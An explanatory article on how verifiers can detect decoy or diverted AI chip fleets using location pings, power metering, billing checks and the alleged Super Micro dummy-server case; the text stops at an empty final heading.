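# Detecting decoy AI chip fleets with utilization, power and billing checks

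## Decoy fleets and what a location check leaves open

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI). Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and only a handful of companies design them, so a government that controls their sale has some control over who can build advanced AI. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and certain other countries since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates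 illicit networks, traces some of the routes in a September analysis, including purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and a chip importer worth $4.6 billion with a complex ownership structure.

Diversion means moving chips, or the use of them, to a place or customer the rules forbid. Officials struggle to spot it. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, export officials have no accurate and reliable way to learn where chips end up after they ship. IAPS recommends pairing a register, which lists chips with their identities, owners and declared sites, with a location check, which tests whether a listed chip answers from its declared site. The operator, who runs the site, declares what is there. The verifier, who might be a regulator, a chipmaker or a treaty inspector, tests that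 declaration without relying on the operator's word.

A decoy fleet is a set of registered chips, or of objects made to look like them, that passes the location check but does no real work. Most of the 2026 experiments that infer a GPU's activity from its power draw test for the opposite problem, an operator who computes in secret, so their results don't automatically apply to one who fakes computing. Location checks address neither problem because they test only where the chips are.

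### How a location check works

In the simplest location check, an inspector visits the site and compares the chips' serial numbers with the register. Most of the technical interest has been in a remote check based on timing.

A trusted computer at a known position, a "landmark" server, sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature against the identity in the register and notes how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply is useless. And because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

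distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore allows at most 150 km between the chip and the landmark. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the true distance is usually well under this limit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Hainan, the island at China's southern end, is roughly 1,900 km from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would need more than 12 milliseconds even through a vacuum. If the reply arrives in five, the chip that signed it is not in Hainan. Each landmark's limit defines a circle, and with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap.

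AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons not to rely on GPS: an operator can spoof the signals, and they often fail to penetrate the walls of a data center. Delay is harder to fake because an operator can slow a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that slowing replies enlarges the area where the chip might be, and that an area that grows to include a forbidden country is itself a reason for suspicion. Ordinary network congestion has the same effect, though, so a slow reply is only a reason to look further.

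The method is cheap and uses existing parts. Modern GPUs can attest to their identity cryptographically, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Location verification is also coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure for its accuracy, about 20 miles at best. Taken as a radius, that gives an area of some 1,250 square miles, more than four times the size of Singapore. This hardly matters for export control, where the question is which country the chip is in. It matters a good deal for comparing the register with an electricity meter, because a meter belongs to one building and a timed reply cannot tie a chip to one building. To do that, the verifier needs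 an inspection, or the operator's declaration and some way of testing it.

### What a pass proves

Passing a location check proves that something holding the registered key answered from within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. If the key cannot leave the chip, the part of the chip that holds the key was also within that distance.

A location check may be most of what is needed to catch a container of GPUs on its way to Shenzhen, but it is far from enough to show that a data center is what its operator declares. The chip only has to sign a challenge, which takes very little computation, so its reply is not evidence that the rest of the chip, its memory and its links to other chips are present and working. A chip that has been idle all month can sign as well as one that has been training models, and the signature contains no information about the customer.

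Chips also can't reply to a timing check during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has plugged them in. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing gives little visibility in these periods. It suggests layering timing as the first line of detection with video or an on-site inspection when an anomaly turns up, and separate checks on who the customer is and who owns the customer. Layering helps with silent chips, but it helps less with a decoy fleet, which is set up to produce no anomaly.

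### Four kinds of decoy

In one kind of decoy fleet, the operator has sold or moved the real servers and shows the inspector replicas. This kind offers the evader the largest gain, because the whole fleet is working elsewhere while the register still lists it at the approved site. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* mentions defendants accused of staging dummy servers at a warehouse. A dummy can pass a visual inspection, but it fails a timed challenge immediately because it has no key.

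The other three are best read as threat models, worked out from what the check measures.

**An evader could remove a board's computing parts and leave its identity key in place.** The board would still pass the location check while the computing parts were used elsewhere. Whether this is possible depends on the design. If the key is in the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, the evader can't take the units without also taking the key, so the decoy fails. The decoy becomes a realistic concern if the check reads the identity of a board or server instead of the processor's own, or if someone has managed to extract a key from its chip.

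A decoy fleet of real chips left idle passes every location check, because the chips are genuine, intact and at their registered location. The operator may be building up a clean record now so that it can divert the chips later, perhaps just after an inspection. This gains time and makes it less likely that anyone is looking when the chips are diverted. The operator may instead be using the idle chips as cover for an undeclared fleet elsewhere. It has to explain the models it trains or the services it sells, and a registered fleet of about the right size is a ready explanation. Waiting to divert the chips seems the more plausible reason, because leaving expensive hardware idle for years is a costly way to maintain a cover story. It might still be worth it if the registered chips are old and the hidden ones are new.

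An operator can keep real chips busy with work that is useful to no one, and list shell companies or friends as the customers. Work run only to draw power or raise usage counters is called synthetic load. It produces a usage record that holds up to closer inspection than an idle fleet would, and that record helps the operator justify buying more chips. Such a justification has become more valuable lately. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia wants customers' names and capacity needs before it allocates chips to neoclouds (cloud firms that buy GPUs and rent them out). That requirement would give operators who want more GPUs a reason to invent customers.

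Diversion of use is easy to confuse with sham customers, but it involves no decoys. For example, a data center in Malaysia might do real, useful, well-paid work for a Chinese company that could not legally import the chips. A Commerce Department rule has covered this case directly since 19 November 2026. As Faisal describes the rule, an overseas data center needs a US license if it supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the rule's measure of computing capacity. Sites already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. Evidence that the chips are heavily used does not settle whether such a site complies, because the dispute is about who the customer is.

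### The chain from chips to revenue

Apart from location checks, all of a verifier's methods for detecting decoys rely on the same expectations: installed chips are expected to do work, which draws power, produces heat and, when done for customers, earns money. Declaring a fleet therefore implies an approximate electricity bill, cooling load and, for a cloud business, income, each of which the verifier can check. Comparing two records that must agree if the declaration is true is called a consistency check.

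The links differ a lot in strength. The link between power and heat is very strong because practically all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. No decoy breaks that link, so if the power records and the heat disagree, the records or the instruments are suspect, not the chips. The link between chips and work is much weaker, since chips in a genuine fleet also break down or sit idle for lack of parts or customers. The link between work and money applies only where there are outside customers, since a laboratory that trains its own models may run its chips at full capacity without invoicing anyone.

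| Kind of decoy | Location check it can pass | What the evader gains | Link that breaks | What a verifier would find further along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummies | Inspection by eye; fails a timed challenge | The whole working fleet, elsewhere | Chips to work: nothing there can compute | Little power or heat and no real income, unless the operator adds a load or invents invoices |
| Boards without computing parts | Timed challenge, if the key still answers; perhaps inspection too | The computing parts | Chips to work: the identity is there and the arithmetic is not | A trickle of power and heat |
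| Idle chips | Both | Time before a later diversion, or cover for a hidden fleet | Chips to work: the chips could compute and do not | Idle-level power and heat; little or no income from use |
| Chips busy for sham customers | Both | A convincing usage record and grounds to buy more | Work to money: no independent customer pays for the output | Power and heat that match the register |

Dummies, stripped boards and idle chips all draw less power than the number of registered chips would suggest, so they look much alike on an electricity meter. An honest data center in a slow month also draws less than expected. Chips that run for sham customers draw the expected amount, and there may be no physical sign of deception at the site.

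A building can draw a lot of power without doing any computing, for example by running electric heaters. Because a busy fleet must draw power, a low reading casts doubt on an operator's claim that its chips are in use, but a high reading supports that claim less than it first appears to.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act. As first introduced, the bill would have required covered chips to carry mechanisms that verify their location within 180 days of enactment (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super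 Micro Case*, 2026).

By the summer the bill had become broader and slower. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it on 28 June as an addition to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. In this text the Commerce Department has a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center chips, and several quite different things count as one:

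- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable, on condition that the US company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips through repair and disposal;
- timed pings through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
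- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Commerce may vary the choice by region and by company. The choice matters against decoys because the mechanisms fail in different ways. Dummies can fool an inventory, especially one scheduled in advance. A ping would expose dummies, but a stripped board could pass it. An attestation is only as reliable as the company that signs it. None of these would flag an idle fleet, and strictly speaking none should, because the mechanism has to reveal illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", and chips sitting idle at their approved address have not moved.

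Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, and an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can arrange what they will see. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this objection does not require it. Nuclear inspectors make their timing less predictable by adding unannounced visits to scheduled ones. Rehman also objects that the bill permits Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, but does not require it to. This second problem is probably more serious for catching decoys, because every consistency check needs a list to start from.

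The wording also softened between March and June. In the committee version that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, but in Huizenga's amendment it "may include" one. Under the June text, the Act also cannot be read to require kill switches, geofencing or location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

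As of early December, the Act is close to passage but not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the NDAA with two other export-control bills. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely, though the final wording could still differ from the June amendment. Critics object to the route as well as the content. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that folding the Act into the defence bill has inhibited debate on it.

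In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports both statements and rightly stresses that the second is weak evidence, since it is one lawmaker's recollection, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked. Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence that tracking is feasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require its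 neocloud customers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

The June text does not require data on utilization, power or billing, though a few provisions come close. The optional record would name an end-user, and a billing check could start from that name. Commerce must later study ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips and estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. The catch-all mechanism is loose enough that a regulator could perhaps accept meter readings under it, if someone persuaded Commerce that they help show a chip has not moved. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid license before it could connect. That would add a second check when a chip comes online, but a licensed chip could then sit idle indefinitely.

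## The alleged dummy-server scheme and other sites that did not add up

The fullest public account of a decoy fleet comes from a criminal case in New York. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The prosecutors accuse them of sending servers to China and showing inspectors replicas in their place. One of the three has since pleaded guilty, another denies the charges, and no trial has yet taken place.

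### What prosecutors allege

The Department of Justice's statement announcing the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the alleged scheme. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, while false records showed Company-1 as the end user.

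Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the firm grew into one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers.

That growth attracted attention inside Super Micro. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which is based on the text of the indictment, reports that the compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was buying. The leases imply that someone had asked where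 the servers would run.

In August 2025, Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse rented by Company-1, where the defendants had allegedly staged non-working dummies in place of servers already in China. Prosecutors say the whole scheme involved thousands of these dummies. In December 2025, the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

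The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and the Department of Justice published stills from the footage and photographs of the dummies, so the evidence for this part of the account is not limited to witnesses. The department did not give the result of either visit in its statement. David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, inferred from the indictment that the compliance function had not detected the scheme.

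### Where the case stands

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy (to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States) and one count of obstruction of justice. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The plea is strong evidence about Sun's conduct, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

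Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December, charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, alongside Liaw and Chang (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China, and used companies he controlled to hide whom the orders were for. The department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Neither Megaspeed nor Super Micro is a defendant. Super Micro says the men deceived it, and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

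### What each check would have shown

If the allegations are true, the evaders expected a person to check serial numbers in a warehouse, so they moved the labels to dummy servers. A dummy should still fail every other check in the chain from chips to revenue.

Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers in the warehouse, not running them. Utilization, power and billing checks can't distinguish a dummy from a genuine server in a sealed box, because neither answers challenges, draws power or earns money.

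| Check | Replica, declared as stored | Real server, declared as stored | Replica, declared as running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers | Agrees, if the labels are right | Agrees | Agrees, if the labels are right |
| Timed challenge | No reply, and none due | No reply, and none due | No reply, which contradicts the declaration |
| Power and heat | None, and none due | None, and none due | A shortfall, unless something else supplies the load |
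| Revenue from use | None, and none due | None, and none due | None, unless the operator invents customers |
| Opening the box and starting the server | Fails | Starts and signs | Fails |

A replica and a real server in storage give the same results until someone opens the box and switches the server on. A verifier would have learned nothing in that warehouse from even the best location check and power meter available. The checks become useful only when the servers are declared "installed and running", or when the declaration includes a date by which they must be.

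The allegedly false leases suggest a check that can be made earlier, which is whether the buyer has a building that could run the servers it has bought. Rough figures are enough. Suppose that a server with eight GPUs costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts at full load. Then $510 million buys about 1,275 servers, which need nearly 13 megawatts before any cooling, and $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, which need more than 60. Both parties to a lease may be in on the deception, but a supply of 60 megawatts also involves a utility, a contract and heavy equipment, so a verifier can ask the utility instead of trusting the lease. The answer would not show whether the servers in the boxes were real, but a buyer with billions of dollars' worth of servers and nowhere to run them should have to explain why.

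### Megaspeed's imports and its data centers

Doubts about Megaspeed began with trade records, long before the December charges. The company, which rents out Nvidia chips, split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Using import data, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. The newspaper later put equipment purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate at $4.8 billion or more, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

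Large chip purchases are normal for a cloud company, but US officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not fit the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had seen on its visits. On the rough figures above, every 10,000 chips in use need about 12.5 megawatts. If the unseen chips were running somewhere in Southeast Asia, at least one large site should have been drawing power for them.

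Such a gap can have innocent causes. Some chips may have been at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and others may have been waiting for installation. Trade databases can also count a server twice if it crosses two borders.

Nvidia's account relies partly on that last explanation. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that company teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found nothing to substantiate the claims of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team look inside some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). At the same hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said that Commerce investigators had asked in May 2025 for records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia had put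 Megaspeed on its no-sale list the following month. Huang said in his written testimony, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China".

Both of Nvidia's statements can be true, but the second weakens the first. If a team does not see inside the boxes, its failure to find evidence of diversion is only weak evidence that the chips were there. The refusal doesn't prove diversion either, since a customer might have commercial or warranty reasons to keep equipment sealed. Nvidia seems to have handled the refusal sensibly by treating it as grounds to stop selling without claiming to know what was in the boxes.

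Bloomberg found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia's chips usually reach data centers inside other firms' servers, often through resellers, so a chipmaker's list of banned customers cannot replace a register that tracks each chip.

Nvidia had also seen another warning sign, Megaspeed's lack of revenue, when it reviewed the company as a prospective customer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Teter told two House committees that neither the lack of revenue nor Megaspeed's ownership had raised concerns. Accepting a new cloud company's lack of revenue is less careless than it sounds, because the company can't earn income from chips before it has them. The same lack of revenue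 would be a much stronger warning sign a year after the chips arrived.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export controls seriously. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company hired an American law firm in November to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance. A census could settle a good part of the dispute if the counters start each machine, check the chips' signed identities against sales records, and publish the total by site, but a list of serial numbers would settle much less. Because the law firm works for Megaspeed, whose records are in question, outsiders would also need a way to repeat the count.

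The reports on Megaspeed describe chips that visitors did not find but mention no replicas, so this may not be a decoy case. The New York Times also reported that Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which would be diversion of use rather than a decoy scheme.

In March 2025, authorities in Singapore were investigating possible fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. The minister, K. Shanmugam, said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, and that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The destination on the paperwork was in doubt. A location check would help verify it once the servers were switched on, and a refusal to switch them on would also be informative.

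All of these cases concern hardware that may be missing from its declared site, so none of them tests whether a verifier could catch secret computing at a site from its power draw. If the diverted servers are running, they are in another country, far from any meter the verifier controls.

### Chips that are still in their boxes

Claiming that servers are in storage is a good cover story because it is often true. Servers can arrive months before a building has its transformers, cooling or grid connection, and operators who order early to secure scarce chips will have to store them. A rule that treated every boxed server as suspect would mostly flag honest firms whose construction is running late.

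Still, storing unused servers is expensive because they lose value every day. If a server loses its value evenly over five years, $510 million worth of servers loses about $280,000 a day. Any servers from the spring shipments that were still in their boxes at the December 2025 inspection in the Super Micro case would have been there for around seven months. Over that time, the full $510 million worth would have lost roughly $60 million in value. Some honest buyers do lose that much to construction delays, but they can usually show the construction site.

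This suggests the register should record whether each chip is stored, awaiting installation, or running and, for any chip not yet running, its intended site and start date. A chip that is still not reporting after that date does not match its declaration. The operator may have a good reason for an extension, but each request should trigger an inspection, because otherwise an evader could renew "awaiting installation" forever.

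Before the date arrives, the verifier can sample. The inspector, not the host, picks boxes at random, has each server started, and sends its chips a signed challenge. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is fake and the inspector tests *n* boxes, the chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If half the stock is fake, opening five boxes at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one fake. If a tenth is fake, opening 30 boxes gives about a 96% chance. If nearly every box holds a replica, as prosecutors allege of the boxes standing in for servers that had already gone to China, opening one or two would probably be enough. The sampling fails if the host can steer the inspector towards particular pallets, so the alleged management of auditors' access matters as much as the dummies.

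A successful sample shows that the servers were there on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware mentions schemes in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, so the verifier also has to cover the time between visits. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with stored material and put tamper-evident seals on the containers. Seals would suit boxed servers well, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open the box until installation. The seals then have to come off, and the building's electricity use should start to rise.

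## Matching facility power and heat to the chip register

A verifier can use the register to predict how much a building's electricity use should rise when its servers start work. The verifier takes the list of servers from the register, adds up their idle and busy power using published measurements, and allows for cooling to predict what the site's electricity meter should read. A reading well below the prediction means that chips are idle, missing or fake, and the verifier needs more than one reading to find out which.

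### The power balance

An idle server draws a steady amount of power for its fans, memory and waiting chips, and it draws more when it works. If it spends a share *u* of its time on jobs that load it fully, its average power is

server power = idle power + *u* × (loaded power − idle power)

Here *u* is utilization, as a share of time. The building also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in transformers and power supplies. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The full balance is

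facility power = PUE × (sum of server power over all servers) + other loads

"Other loads" are whatever else shares the meter, such as offices or another tenant.

Brookhaven National Laboratory published power measurements for a common server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). Metered at the power strip in its rack, the server drew 1.86 kW idle, 7.92 kW while training a language model, and 8.43 kW in a stress test of its GPUs and central processors (CPUs). Its draw stayed well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. Training an image classifier took only 4.68 or 6.26 kW, depending on how many images the server handled at once. A server that trains the classifier at 4.68 kW all day therefore uses about as much energy as one that trains the language model for 47% of the day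 and sits idle for the rest.

The straight-line formula is a fair approximation. It predicts the power of all three training runs to within about 11% when its end points are the idle and stress-test figures and *u* is the GPU utilization that Latif and colleagues recorded.

Measured power also depends on where the meter is. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, used the sensors built into the processors and found that a server with four H100s draws about 420 W when idle. Doubling that for eight GPUs gives about 840 W, less than half the Brookhaven figure. The processor sensors leave out fans, storage and network cards, which probably explains much of the gap. A verifier should take the idle and loaded figures from the same kind of meter.

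Vercellino and colleagues then simulated a year at a 10 MW site with 2,840 of these four-GPU servers, using job patterns adapted from a Shanghai AI laboratory. They left out cooling, so the PUE is effectively 1. Average power rose almost linearly, from 2.38 MW with jobs on 20% of the servers to 5.91 MW with jobs on 80%, partly because they built the site's load from measurements of single servers. The peak is more useful to a verifier. Even with every server occupied, the site drew only about 7.3 MW. A verifier who divided that by the rated 3.52 kW per server would count some 2,070 servers and wrongly conclude that more than a quarter of the fleet was missing.

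PUE varies a lot between sites. In the Uptime Institute's annual survey of data-center operators, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report an average of 1.52, though almost a quarter of respondents work at a site with a PUE below 1.3. Larger sites tend to have lower PUEs, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when sites are weighted by capacity. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it estimates the size of AI data centers. A figure of 1.3 is reasonable for a new site, but a verifier should not assume it for a particular building. These figures are also annual averages, and a site needs more cooling in hot weather than in cold.

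### A site with 8,000 chips

Suppose a register lists 1,000 servers with eight chips each. Assume that each server draws 2 kW idle and 8 kW loaded, which is close to the Brookhaven measurements, that the PUE is 1.3, and that nothing else shares the meter. The site then draws 10.4 MW (1.3 × 1,000 × 8 kW) when every server is loaded and 2.6 MW when every server is idle.

Now suppose the meter averages 6.5 MW over a month. Dividing by the PUE leaves 5 MW for the servers, and many combinations of fleet size and utilization add up to 5 MW:

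| Servers present | Share of time busy | Chips missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 900 | 59% | 800 |
| 800 | 71% | 1,600 |
| 700 | 86% | 2,400 |
| 625 | 100% | 3,000 |

An honest cloud company with customers for half its capacity has the same electricity bill as one that has shipped 3,000 chips abroad and runs the rest at full load. The reading does set a minimum, because fewer than 625 servers could not have used that much power, provided that the PUE and server figures are right and no other equipment made up the difference. This minimum falls quickly as the site uses less power. At 2.6 MW, the whole fleet might be present and idle, or 250 servers might be running at full load with the other 750 gone.

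### Separating idle chips from missing ones

Meters on individual racks help, though less than one might expect. At Brookhaven a rack holds five of these servers, so the example site would have 200 racks. A full rack draws at least 10 kW when its servers are on, so every rack in a half-used fleet with all its servers on would read at least that much. If the operator has emptied 75 racks, those 75 read zero and the other 125 read 40 kW each.

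A more careful operator would remove a server or two from each rack. Rack-level power readings would then be ambiguous, as the building's are, because three busy servers draw 24 kW and five half-busy servers average 25 kW. A long record may resolve the ambiguity, because five servers should sometimes draw well above 24 kW, which three cannot do. Metering each server separately is better still, since an idle server draws 2 kW and an absent one draws nothing. Honest operators do switch off unused servers to save electricity, so a zero reading should lead to a request to turn the server on.

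A full-load test needs no extra meters. The verifier picks an hour at short notice, and the operator must run the same heavy job on every registered server during that hour. The site draws 10.4 MW if all 1,000 servers are there, but if only 625 are, the servers alone can draw at most 6.5 MW. The verifier has to choose the job because power draw depends on it. The Brookhaven server drew 7.97 kW when the stress test ran only on its GPUs, about 5% less than when the test also used its CPUs.

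The test uses 8,000 chip-hours (one chip for one hour each), or about 0.14% of the fleet's monthly capacity. The interruption is probably a bigger objection than the lost capacity, since a cloud company would have to suspend its customers' jobs. Testing one hall at a time would reduce the disruption, as long as the tests are too close together for anyone to move servers between halls.

Following the full-load hour with an hour at idle makes the test more precise, because the drop in power excludes any load that stays constant through both hours, such as the offices or a neighbouring tenant. In the example, power should fall by 1.3 × 1,000 × 6 kW, or 7.8 MW, but with 375 servers missing it falls by only 4.9 MW. Heaters switched on for the test and off afterwards would still add to the drop, so the result depends on how well the verifier knows what is plugged in.

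### How many missing chips a meter can reveal

During a full-load test, the verifier's estimate of the number of servers is

servers = facility power ÷ (PUE × loaded power)

A percentage error in the PUE or loaded power causes roughly the same percentage error in the server count. If the verifier knows only that the PUE is between 1.2 and 1.4, a reading of 10.4 MW is consistent with 929 to 1,083 servers. More than 500 chips could be missing without contradicting the records.

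Power draw under load is often the larger source of error. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that a model fitted to measurements estimated the power draw of an eight-GPU H100 server during training with an average error of 11.5%. Using the manufacturer's rated power instead gave errors of 27–37%.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Before accusing anyone, a verifier would want a shortfall of perhaps twice the combined error, which for the 8,000-chip site gives these thresholds:

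| What the verifier works from | Error in server power | Error in PUE or meter | Shortfall worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated server power, rough PUE | 30% | 8% | 62%, or 5,000 chips |
| Model fitted to measurements, rough PUE | 11.5% | 8% | 28%, or 2,200 chips |
| A set job measured on sample servers, PUE measured that day | 2% | 3% | 7%, or 580 chips |
| The same job, with the verifier's meters on the server supply | 2% | 1% | 4.5%, or 360 chips |

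The errors in the last two rows are guesses at what careful measurement could achieve, so those thresholds are only rough. The first row, if anything, understates the problem with using rated power, because that error runs mostly in one direction and makes every honest fleet look too small. The difference between the rows is still large. In the example, the error of the crudest method would hide the 3,000 missing chips, while the other methods would clearly reveal them.

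Averaging the readings over a year does little to lower these thresholds, because most of the error comes from the assumed values rather than random noise. The thresholds also allow more missing chips at larger sites. At a site with 100,000 chips, 4.5% is 4,500 chips, and an evader could take 2% or 3% of the chips from several large sites while staying below the threshold at each one. Opening servers at random and challenging their chips is a better check against this.

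Cooling and electrical overhead doesn't shrink in proportion to the computing load, because pumps keep running and transformers keep losing power. At full load, the example site has 2.4 MW of overhead. If half of that is fixed, the idle site draws 3.5 MW instead of 2.6 MW, and a verifier who still divides the site's power by 1.3 will conclude that a completely idle fleet is busy 12% of the time.

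Network switches and storage also draw power. Epoch AI assumes that they and similar equipment add 14% to the power of the AI servers. In the example, that would be 1.12 MW, as much as 140 busy servers use. A verifier who leaves out this load could overlook 1,120 missing chips, and an operator who exaggerates it could hide the same number of chips. The check therefore requires a count of the switches as well as the chips.

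### Who controls the power data

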